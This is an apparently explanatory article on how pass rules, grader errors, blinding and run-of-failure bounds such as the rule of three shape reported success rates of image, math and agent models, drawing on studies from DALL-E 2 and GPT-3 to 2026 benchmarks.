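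The comments don't list the five successful prompts, and the total depends on borderline cases that a rubric should settle. A strict grader would pass only the three prompts that had at least one plainly correct image: the couple in the rain, a pair of patterned basketballs, and an elephant behind a tree. A lenient grader would also pass three debatable prompts, for a total of six. For one of these, an image showed seven pieces of pear, as requested, but they couldn't all have come from one pear. For another, an image showed a tomato and a pumpkin, with a fork that was "perhaps" stuck in the pumpkin. For the third, two images showed turkeys through a screen that might have been in a window instead of a door.

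Using the first batch of images of the couple, the results are:

| Pass rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one of ten | 5 of 14 prompts, or 3 to 6 depending on the borderline cases |
| Majority | 1 of 14 prompts |
| All ten | 0 of 14 prompts |
| Average rate | 8 to 12 of 140 images, or 6% to 9% |

DALL-E 2 did fairly well on the prompt about a couple in the rain, which accounted for at least half of all the correct images, and failed completely on most of the others. From the average rate alone, a reader would think it occasionally succeeded on every prompt.

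Marcus and colleagues say the right measure depends on the purpose. If a graphic artist will choose from the images, they consider it reasonable to judge the system by its best result out of ten or even a hundred. They want a much higher standard for systems that people must trust when safety is at stake. Their test is now useful mainly as an example of how pass rules work, because it covered one model from 2022 and used few prompts, and the researchers judged the images themselves.

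### Averaging people's answers

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested the same model, DALL-E 2, with simpler prompts and many more raters. They chose 15 relations, such as "on", "under" and "helping", and wrote five prompts for each. The model produced 18 images per prompt. Each of 169 people saw the images for ten prompts and selected those that matched the prompt. On average, people selected 22.2% of the images for a prompt (95% interval 18.3% to 26.6%).

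Conwell and Ullman summarise their results as about 22% of images matching their prompts, but the figure is an average of people's judgments. It could mean that everyone accepted the same 22% of images, in which case the model succeeds about one time in five. It could also mean that each image convinced 22% of the people who saw it, in which case the model produces ambiguous images and may never clearly succeed.

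The overall average also hides large differences between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for a child touching a bowl but 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspect that the model was trained on many pictures of children and bowls, so it could draw the first scene without understanding the relation.

Requiring only one success could hide this contrast. If 11% of images for the monkey and iguana were clearly correct, a batch of 18 would contain at least one such image about 88% of the time, so both prompts would probably pass.

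Conwell and Ullman note that it is hard to say what level of agreement shows understanding, and they compared the acceptance rate for each relation with three thresholds. The rate was significantly above 0% for all 15 relations, above 25% for three, and above 50% for none. These results could count as a complete success if the question is whether DALL-E 2 can ever produce an acceptable image, or as a complete failure if it is expected to work more often than not.

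Later models do better on some of these relations, as Fu and colleagues' test of DALL·E 3 showed.

### Counting objects with four tries

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 image models on prompts for 1 to 15 objects, such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style." Each model drew four images per prompt, and five graduate students checked the number of objects. A model passed a prompt if at least one of the four images was correct.

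Even with this generous rule, the best model, Google's Imagen 3, passed only 43% of prompts, and the weakest, Recraft V3, passed 25%. Models passed roughly 60% to 80% of prompts for up to five objects, but nearly all passed fewer than 10% of prompts for eleven or more.

The score of 43% gives only a wide range for how often a single image was correct. If every successful prompt had exactly one correct image, about 11% of Imagen 3's images were correct, and if all four were correct each time, 43% were. The students' grades could have narrowed this range, but the pass rule counts one success the same as four.

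Counting is still difficult for newer image models. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two methods designed for counting, with requests for 1 to 100 objects. Accuracy fell sharply as the number increased, and every system was weak above 50. Most of the grading was automatic, but people also checked 14,400 images, and their grades supported the automatic ones for up to 50 objects.

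In another counting test, from *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), human graders gave 2,280 images an average score of 79.3%. Guo and colleagues' 43% is instead the share of prompts with at least one success in four. The two tests also used different prompts, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much image models have improved.

### When the limit is money or time

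For a long task, the number of samples may be a poor measure of how much work the model did. One attempt can last a minute or three days, and the model can abandon several approaches and start again within it. The evaluator may then limit the cost or duration of each attempt.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An attempt ended when the model found a proof or disproof, had spent $300, or had worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

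The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer could check every step instead of a person. The checker accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the required statement, with no extra assumptions. This removes disagreement between raters, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, reviewed the 18 statements that a program had translated into Lean. The other 50 came from an existing public library. A model can also fail because it finds a correct argument but can't write it in Lean within the budget.

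The price list affected the result. OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so the test software used an older model's price, which turned out to be about half the actual one. During the scored run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405 at the actual price, and Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. At the older model's price, it would have been within the limit. With a limit of $200 at the actual price, neither of the two credited solutions would have counted. The model might have worked differently under another limit, since it had access to its remaining budget.

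Epoch AI, which ran the test, also made further attempts with larger budgets and different software settings. Over all attempts, including the scored run, GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

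The model therefore solved five conjectures at least once, but only two every time, the same two it solved in the scored run. Most of the other conjectures had between two and five attempts, 172 in total, without a solution.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns readers not to treat the five conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved across all attempts as a score, because the budgets, settings and number of attempts varied. The scored run used roughly $20,000 of computing, or about $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together used more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The five solutions are good evidence that the model can solve these conjectures, but the total can't be compared with the result of a model that had one attempt at $300.

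Results from outside such a test are even harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. That total also counts a conjecture if at least one attempt succeeded, but nobody knows how many attempts people and companies made. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and leave out failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate.

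A budget can also limit how much text a model produces. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem for a separate collection of unsolved problems, with each run limited to one million tokens (small pieces of text) of output. A program checks each solution, and a mathematician confirms it before it enters the headline count.

### Can the user pick the best output?

A designer who wants one picture of the cubes can request ten, recognise a correct one immediately and throw away the rest, so nine failures do little harm. The chance of at least one success in k images is then the right measure, provided that k is the number of images the designer would actually look through.

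The measure assumes that someone or something can identify the successful output. Chen and colleagues showed how much this matters with a version of Codex trained further on correct programs. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem, and 77.5% with 100 programs per problem and tests that reliably picked out a correct one. Choosing the program with the highest average probability according to the model, instead of using tests, raised the figure only to 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible improvement.

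A person can check an image of the cubes at a glance, and a computer can check a proof in Lean, but a long medical answer or an ordinary written proof is much harder to check. If users can't recognise the best output, a score that requires only one good sample will overstate how often they end up with a good one. Such a score is also more sensitive to raters' mistakes, because one wrongly accepted sample is enough for a pass.

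Some outputs can't be thrown away, because a wrong attempt may, for example, refund the wrong order, and a later correct attempt doesn't undo that. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The models had 20 attempts at each task, each starting from a fresh copy of the records. Programs checked whether the model had made all the required changes and no others. For a few tasks, the evaluation also graded the model's final message.

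Qwen3.8-27B attempted each task 20 times. It completed 51.7% of tasks on an average attempt, 89.4% at least once and 10.9% every time, so its results were mixed on about 78% of them. The model could be described as able to do nine tasks in ten if one success is enough to pass a task, but as dependable on only one in ten if all 20 attempts must succeed.

The gap between two models also depends on whether the verdict uses their average success rate or the share of tasks they complete on every attempt. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on an average attempt and Kimi-K3 completed 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. On all 20 attempts, they completed 47.5% and 17.6% of tasks, a gap of 30 points. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after the model had made valid changes to the records, so a user might not notice the failure.

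A user who can't choose among several outputs should normally start with the average success rate, which gives the chance that a single request will work. Jiang and colleagues make this point about software engineers, who typically run a coding system once and need it to succeed. The average must come from prompts like the user's own, because a model's success rate can vary widely from prompt to prompt.

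Requiring every sample to succeed makes sense if the user will repeat the same task and each failure is serious. The evaluator should set k, the number of samples, to match how many times the user will repeat the task, because the rule becomes very strict as k grows. If one failure in a hundred is acceptable, a model that succeeds 99% of the time is good enough, but an evaluator who demands 20 successes out of 20 will reject it about 18% of the time.

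The majority rule suits fewer users. It can help when software collects several answers to the same question and returns the most common one, but voting can't combine ten pictures of cubes. The rule also gives the same verdict for six successes out of ten as for ten out of ten.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version further trained on tasks of this kind. The trained version did better on single attempts in all five areas of business, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. When a task counted as solved after at least one success in five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts it almost disappeared. This suggests that the training mainly helped the model repeat solutions it could already find occasionally. The training would therefore matter a great deal to someone who runs the model once, but very little to someone who can run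 it 20 times and choose among the results.

The best settings also depend on the rule. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when drawing a single program, but 0.8 worked best when the rule required at least one success in 100. More variety makes each program less likely to work, but it also makes the programs less likely to all fail in the same way. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, describe a similar trade-off in language models that can fill in a text in any order. Always filling in the most predictable parts first improves single outputs, but extra samples add less because they resemble one another. An evaluator who tests every model at low temperature and then counts any success in 100 will underestimate the results a user could get by raising the temperature.

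The evaluator should choose the rule and k before seeing the grades, for the same reason that the rubric should be fixed beforehand. Publishing the number of successes and samples for every prompt also helps. Readers who see "three out of ten" instead of only "pass" can calculate the average rate, check whether a majority succeeded, and estimate the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, or that all k do, for any k up to ten.

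## How grading mistakes add up when one success is enough

When one success in k samples is enough to pass a prompt, every extra sample gives the rater another chance to pass a wrong output by mistake. Suppose a model can never draw the cubes correctly, and a rater passes a wrong image with probability f. If the rater's mistakes on different images are independent, the formula for at least one success applies with f in place of p, and the model passes with probability

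1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a rater wrongly passes 5% of incorrect images (f = 5%), the chance of passing at least one is 40% when grading ten incorrect images and over 99% when grading a hundred. To keep the risk of a false verdict at 5%, the rater could wrongly pass only about one image in 200 when grading ten, or one in 2,000 when grading a hundred. Other pass rules are much less sensitive to these mistakes. With ten incorrect images, the same rater would pass a majority only about three times in a million. The average success rate the rater reported would be about 5% for any number of incorrect images.

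If the model sometimes succeeds, some passes are real and some aren't. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the share of passes that are wrong. For a grader who never rejects a correct output, it is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 5%, about 10% of passes are wrong when p = 0.3, 49% when p = 0.05 and 83% when p = 0.01. A pass is therefore least trustworthy when successes are rare. Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of passes that are wrong, but it raises the chance of at least one pass, right or wrong.

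Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on the programming problems that Chen and colleagues used for Codex. They treated the original tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, using the original tests to select a program from many of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for wrongly accepted programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

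Most of the wrong passes came from a few problems with poor tests. An average error rate doesn't show how much the risk varies between problems. Suppose a rater passes half of the wrong images for one prompt in ten and none for the others. The average is still 5%, but after ten images, impossible prompts with unreliable grading almost always pass and the rest never do. About 10% of impossible prompts therefore pass, instead of the 40% that would pass if every prompt had a 5% error rate.

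Raters also reject correct outputs, which lowers the apparent success probability. If a rater misses 5% of correct images, a model with p = 0.3 still has about a 97% chance of at least one recognised success in ten. If all ten must succeed, the same error rate cuts the chance of passing from 35% to 21% for a model with p = 0.9. Stroebl and colleagues consider missed successes less of a problem when one is enough, because the model can try again. But trying again doesn't help if the rater has misread a criterion and rejects every correct image.

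### Correcting an observed rate

An evaluator who knows how often raters make each kind of mistake can correct the average success rate. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that raters pass. Raters then pass a share

q = sp + f(1 − p)

of all outputs. Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula using specificity (1 − f), the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects. With s = 95% and f = 5%, the formula corrects an observed rate of 32% to 30%, but one of 8% to 3.3%.

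The correction adjusts a rate over many outputs but cannot identify which passes are wrong. If one of ten images passes, the corrected rate is 5.6%, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether that image is correct. Someone has to look at that image again if the verdict depends on one success.

Even for an average, the formula fails when the observed rate is below f, because the result is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) in a hand-labelled set, so the paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Negative results can also come from too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labels, and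 three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction becomes unstable when s is close to f, because the grader then barely separates right from wrong outputs. With s = 60% and f = 50%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in this situation.

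A grader that misses most true cases causes a related problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge that found only about a fifth of the faults in a customer-facing system. By the paper's rough calculation, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, and a report of no faults would give almost no information about the true rate.

The error rates are estimates, so the final interval should include their uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

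### Grading apparent successes twice

A simple remedy is to send every image that passes to a second rater and count it only if that rater also passes it. If both raters wrongly pass 5% of wrong images, and their mistakes are independent, a wrong image passes both with probability 0.25%. The chance that a model with no real successes passes after ten images falls from 40% to

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^10 = 2.5%.

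This takes much less work than grading everything twice. The second rater sees one image for every twenty that the first rater grades if the model never succeeds, and about a third of the images if p = 0.3.

Requiring two passes also removes some real successes, but usually not enough to matter under this rule. A model with p = 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten images. If each rater also misses 5% of correct images, a single rater reports a success 63% of the time, while requiring two passes lowers that to 39%, close to the true figure. An evaluator who wants the average success rate should have some of the failed images regraded too, because a second rater who sees only passed images can only lower the rate.

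The 2.5% figure assumes that raters err independently, but they often make the same mistakes. If the rubric doesn't say whether the cubes must touch, two raters may both accept a floating red cube that the evaluator would reject. Some errors are also hard to see, like those that the judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' study overlooked in proofs, and a second rater may well miss them too.

The table shows how quickly shared mistakes weaken the remedy. In each row, the model draws ten images, all wrong, and the first rater passes wrong images 5% of the time.

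| Chance that the second rater repeats a wrong pass | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 40% |

A third rater adds little protection if all three read an unclear criterion the same way. The evaluator then has to clarify the criterion and regrade the images it affects.

### When people checked the automatic judges

Developers often finish training an image model with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for images that an automatic check accepts. Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to get correct images. The base model, which has not had RL, draws N images, and a program called a picker keeps the one it scores highest. Bhatnagar (2026) compared the two methods in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, using the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions.

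Two automatic judges graded the images. One detected objects and applied rules about their number, colour and position. The other was a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. In the main test, an image counted as correct only if both passed it.

Three people who were not authors and didn't know the study's hypotheses also graded images, giving 6,371 labels in total. Two of them, both vision-language model researchers, gave nearly all the labels in three human checks, each of which covered all 398 prompts. Most images had only one human grade. Of the images both researchers graded, they agreed on 98 of 100 in the first check, 130 of 133 in the second and 122 of 123 in the third.

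In the third check, a program went through the base model's images for each prompt in random order and chose the first that both automatic judges passed. People rejected 8.4% of these images. For prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, they rejected about one in five.

An earlier hand check found no mistakes in 50 images that both judges passed. With an error rate of 8.4%, a check of 50 images would find no mistakes only about 1% of the time, so the two sets of images probably differed. Searching until something passes brings in more images from hard prompts. Correct images are rare for those prompts, so a larger share of the passes is wrong.

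The average rates barely showed these mistakes because the automatic judges' wrong passes and missed successes nearly cancelled out. When the program could choose among eight images, its success rate was 68.8% by the automatic judges' grades and 69.8% by people's grades.

Bhatnagar also had apparent successes checked by hand in a much longer search. The RL model had solved 20 prompts that the base model had failed in 128 attempts each. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the automatic judges passed at least one base-model image for 12 of the 20. A person checked the passed images and confirmed a success for only 10 of those 12 prompts. The true number of prompts the base model solved may be higher, because nobody checked the images that the judges rejected.

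Some of these decisions depended on how people read the rubric. When two people first graded the images for prompts that only one model seemed to solve, they disagreed on 46 of 407 images, and the same person was stricter in 44 of those. Random mistakes by two equally careful people would have split more evenly. Most of the disagreements were about colour. After written rules settled points such as when cut fruit counts as pink, they agreed on 396 of 408. They knew by then that some images were disputed, so the higher agreement isn't an independent test of the rules.

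Selection can also make an automatic judge less reliable. In the first human check, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 base-model images for each prompt. People found 70.4% of these picks correct, compared with 75.9% of single images from the RL model. The vision-language judge rated 77.1% and 76.6% correct, respectively, so the gap disappeared. Of the images people found wrong, it passed 34.7% of the picks but only 18.8% of the RL images. Bhatnagar suggests that when a vision-language model prefers a wrong image to 15 others, the error tends to be one that such models overlook.

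Adding another judge of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. A vision-language model from a different developer passed 32.2% of the wrong picks, and one four times as large as the original judge passed 33.1%. Correcting the judge's score with error rates from the RL images alone wouldn't have solved it either. With those rates (s = 95.0% and f = 18.8%), the correction would lower the judge's 77.1% for the picks only to 76.5%, still about 6 points above the human figure. The evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each model and method of selection.

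### Hiding information from raters

Raters may grade an image differently if they know which model drew it, so evaluators usually hide the model's name, which is called blinding. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for proofs, and Bhatnagar did it for images. Raters can still recognize a model by its style, so Bhatnagar showed one grader 48 images and asked which of the two models had made each. The grader was right 20 times, no better than guessing, but the two researchers who did most of the grading didn't take this test.

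It also makes sense to hide the sample number from raters. A rater who has rejected nine images and knows that a pass will end the series may become more lenient, or may accept the tenth because it looks better than the first nine. Mixing the images in random order with images from other prompts removes most of these clues.

One part of Bhatnagar's third check couldn't use this precaution. When a person rejected the first base-model image for a prompt, they viewed up to seven more, one at a time, until one passed. People accepted a base-model image for 79.1% of prompts, exactly the same share as for the RL model, which had only one image per prompt. But the base model had up to eight chances for an image to be passed by mistake, while the RL model had one, and nobody regraded the images that ended the series.

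Bhatnagar couldn't say how much this helped the base model, but we can make a rough estimate. The graders looked at 827 further images and passed 84. If they wrongly passed 2% of the incorrect ones, about 15 of those 84 passes were false, which would make the 79.1% up to 4 points too high. The result for position prompts is safer. People found a correct image among eight for 51.9% of those prompts, while 92.4% of single RL images were correct, so removing wrong passes from the series would widen the gap.

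A second rater shouldn't see the first grade either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automatic judge's verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this could bias people towards the verdict. A second rater who receives only images that passed can infer the first grade even when it's hidden, so the evaluator can mix in images that failed. This also shows how many successes the first rater missed. In the search with 1,024 attempts, Bhatnagar mixed the base model's apparent successes with images from the RL model, so the person checking them couldn't assume that every image came from the base model.

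## How many failed samples show that a model cannot do a task

If an evaluator samples ten images of the red and blue cubes and raters correctly fail all ten, the observed success rate is 0%, but the model may still be able to draw the cubes. The evaluator can calculate which values of p, the model's true success rate, would make ten failures unlikely.

### The rule of three

The chance that n independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. To find the largest p that a run of n failures leaves open at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

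(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten failures in a row, the upper limit on p is 26%. If p were any higher, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval gives an upper limit of 31% instead, because it allows only a 2.5% risk of error in each direction.

A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about

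3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. It is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

The rule is familiar from medicine, where a new treatment may have caused no serious harm only because few patients have received it. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Colombi, Beraha and colleagues credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential 1983 discussion of why seeing no cases doesn't mean there is no risk. In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues urged doctors to report an upper bound on the risk of complications that hadn't yet occurred.

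| Failures without a success | Exact upper bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

An evaluator needs at least log(0.05) / log(1 − ε) failures in a row to rule out a success probability of ε or more with 95% confidence. That is 29 failures to rule out 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. At 99% confidence, the numbers rise to 44, 90 and 459.

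A finite run of failures can support the claim that p is at most ε, but it cannot establish that p is exactly zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) makes this its central point. For example, a model with p = 0.005% would fail 1,000 times in a row 95% of the time.

A model can also be below the limit and still not produce the run of failures needed to show it. Chang calculates that a model with p = 0.5% has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row. If at least one sample succeeds, the evaluator knows that the model can do the task and has to estimate how often. One success in 299 samples gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

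In Bhatnagar's long search, after 128 failed samples on a prompt, the model's chance of success per sample could still have been as high as 2.3%. The base model later succeeded on half of the 20 prompts.

The formula assumes that the evaluator chose n in advance and that raters recognise every success. If raters pass only a share s of correct outputs, the upper bound on p is the formula's bound divided by s. After ten failures, p could be as high as 27% if s = 95%, or 43% if s = 60%.

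### How much the prior matters

A 95% confidence bound of 26% doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 26%. To calculate such a probability, the evaluator needs a prior, which says how likely each value of p was before the test. A common choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a successes and b failures that the evaluator has already seen. After n new failures, the parameters become a and b + n, and the expected value of p is

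a / (a + b + n).

This is also the probability that the next sample will succeed. The table compares four priors after ten failures. The Jeffreys prior is a standard default that gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1.

| Prior | Expected p before | Expected p after ten failures | 95% probability that p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 8% | 24% |
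| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| Failure expected (a = 1, b = 9) | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Success expected (a = 4, b = 1) | 80% | 27% | 47% |

With ten samples, the upper limit ranges from 15% to 47%, depending on the prior. After 299 failures, the four limits range from 0.6% to 2.5%. The highest is still about four times the lowest because, when every sample fails, the only successes in the calculation are those built into the prior.

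A low expected value of p can also give false confidence. Under the Jeffreys prior, it falls to 5% after only nine failures, so Chang recommends that evaluators check how uncertain the estimate is before acting on a value close to zero.

None of these priors gives any probability to p being exactly zero. An evaluator who wants a probability that the model can never succeed has to give p = 0 some probability from the start. Suppose they give it 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over all values of p. Ten failures are certain if p = 0 and have an average probability of 1/11 otherwise, so the probability that p = 0 rises to 11/12, or 92%. If the evaluator instead spreads the other 50% evenly over values up to 10%, ten failures raise it only to 62%. The conclusion that the model "probably can't" do the task therefore depends largely on the success rates the evaluator assumed for models that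 can.

### When there are many prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and the model's chance of success per sample, p, is 5% on every one. If an evaluator draws 59 samples per prompt, about five prompts will produce no successes by chance. An evaluator who applied the single-prompt bound to those five would wrongly report that p is below 5% on each.

The simplest remedy is to divide the accepted risk of error, α, among all M prompts. The bound for every prompt without a success then becomes approximately

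log(M/α) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm and α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. With one prompt, this is the rule of three again. With 100 prompts, the numerator rises from 3 to 7.6, and the evaluator needs 149 samples per prompt to rule out 5%. With 1,000 prompts, 194 samples per prompt are enough. The number needed per prompt therefore grows slowly, although the evaluator has to pay for it on every prompt.

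In Marcus and colleagues' test of DALL-E 2, nine of the 14 prompts produced no fully correct image in ten tries. For a single prompt chosen beforehand, p could still be as high as 26% after that result. For a claim about all nine prompts at once, the exact version of the correction raises this upper limit to 43%.

Colombi and colleagues call this correction conservative because it allows for all M prompts failing, even when most have succeeded. They warn that counting only the prompts that failed would void the bound's guarantee, because which prompts fail depends partly on chance.

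Suppose again that p = 5% on each of 100 prompts, but the evaluator draws 90 samples per prompt. The chance that at least one prompt never succeeds is 63%. If two prompts never succeed, correcting for only those two gives an upper bound of 4.0%, which is below the true 5%. Because so few prompts fail, correcting only for the failed ones gives a wrong bound almost every time there are any, or in about 63% of all such tests. Correcting for all 100 prompts gives a valid bound of 8.1%.

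Colombi and colleagues develop a better bound that also uses the number of successes on the other prompts. Prompts with many successes add almost nothing to the correction. They also prove that no method that is always valid can do much better in general than log(K/α) / n, where K is the number of prompts without a success.

If the evaluator decides beforehand to make a claim only when every sample for every prompt fails, they don't need to correct for the number of prompts. The chance that every sample fails is at most the chance that the prompt with the highest success rate p fails n times, so the single-prompt bound holds for every prompt. This is useful for testing many wordings of the same request.

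### Would another prompt have worked?

These bounds apply only to the prompts and settings used. In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that samples can show that a model knows something, but not that it doesn't. The argument was about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that has since been replaced. GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, so the user had to write an opening that made the right answer a likely continuation.

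Gwern reasoned that a model may fail because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt is unclear or contains too few examples, or because the settings favour a poor answer. A failed output alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, whereas a genuine success shows that the model has the ability. Gwern therefore thought that critics should ask whether any prompt works, and should try several approaches and settings before declaring a task impossible. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, from the same year, partly blames bad prompts for GPT-3's results on standard benchmarks.

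*GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about writing fiction with the model, similarly argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. The post compares four slightly different story prompts, each run five times, to show how much the quality of the output could change. Five samples are too few to dismiss any of the prompts, since after five failures the success rate p could still be as high as 45%.

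A model that can do a task may still fail it in thousands of samples because of the sampling settings. A comment in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes prompts for which GPT-3's most likely answer is wrong. At temperature 0, the model returns that same wrong answer every time, so a hundred samples are no better evidence than one. At temperature 1, with a step that ranks several outputs and keeps the best, it might be right almost every time. According to the comment, this had happened with some of the failures that people were sharing.

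### The dispute over GPT-3

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis thought poor prompts did not fully explain GPT-3's failures. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, they argued that the model wrote fluently but had little grasp of what its words meant. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

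Marcus and Davis expected people to reply that a different wording would work, and they gave one that did. They introduced the story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe", and GPT-3 chose "safe". But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

The one success is weak evidence, because a model guessing between the two answers would be right half the time. Gwern's claim that success shows knowledge holds only if a lucky guess is unlikely. Five correct answers in a row to such questions would be stronger evidence, since guessing would produce them only 3% of the time.

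Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests of GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt the game handled well without recording how many. Nobody can therefore use the list to estimate how often GPT-3 failed on difficult prompts in general.

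The list does give Gwern's argument some support. The prompts had stayed on it because the game handled them badly, yet 45% of the tests on GPT-3 itself succeeded. So a failure in one version of the system was a poor guide to what another version would do.

The temperature setting mattered too. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. When asked how to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, GPT-3 at temperature 0 suggested sawing the door in half, and at 0.7 it suggested taking the table apart. But another prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth, and GPT-3 gave the right birthplace at 0 and the wrong one at 0.7. We can learn almost nothing from a single failure at 0.7 about how often the model would succeed, because p could still be as high as 95%.

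The dispute continued when OpenAI improved the model. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander retried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and got four correct answers. In response, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their prompts on a newer version, with one sample each (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022). They counted 40 successes (50%), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate in 2020 was 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

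Davis and Marcus also pointed out that retesting only the prompts a model failed earlier can detect improvement but not deterioration. In one of their prompts, six frogs are on a log, two leave, and three more arrive. GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

Luck makes such a retest even harder to interpret. A model with a 50% chance of success on each of six prompts will succeed on at least four of them 34% of the time, even if it hasn't changed. Outputs for the grape juice prompt varied between samples. Alexander's was clearly correct, but the one Davis and Marcus received said the drink wouldn't taste great, and they graded it as flawed.

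Davis (2022) later tested a more favourable claim about GPT-3 and again reported every example. A LessWrong forum user had claimed that GPT-3 could often recognise nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real". Davis suspected that the model was reacting to unusual questions, whether or not they made sense. He thought the original prompt was unfair, because a person might also say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. His version added "I don't know" as a third reply and included several examples.

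GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to several that Davis considered easy. When it gave an actual answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded it did better than chance but was unreliable, and warned that the sample was very small.

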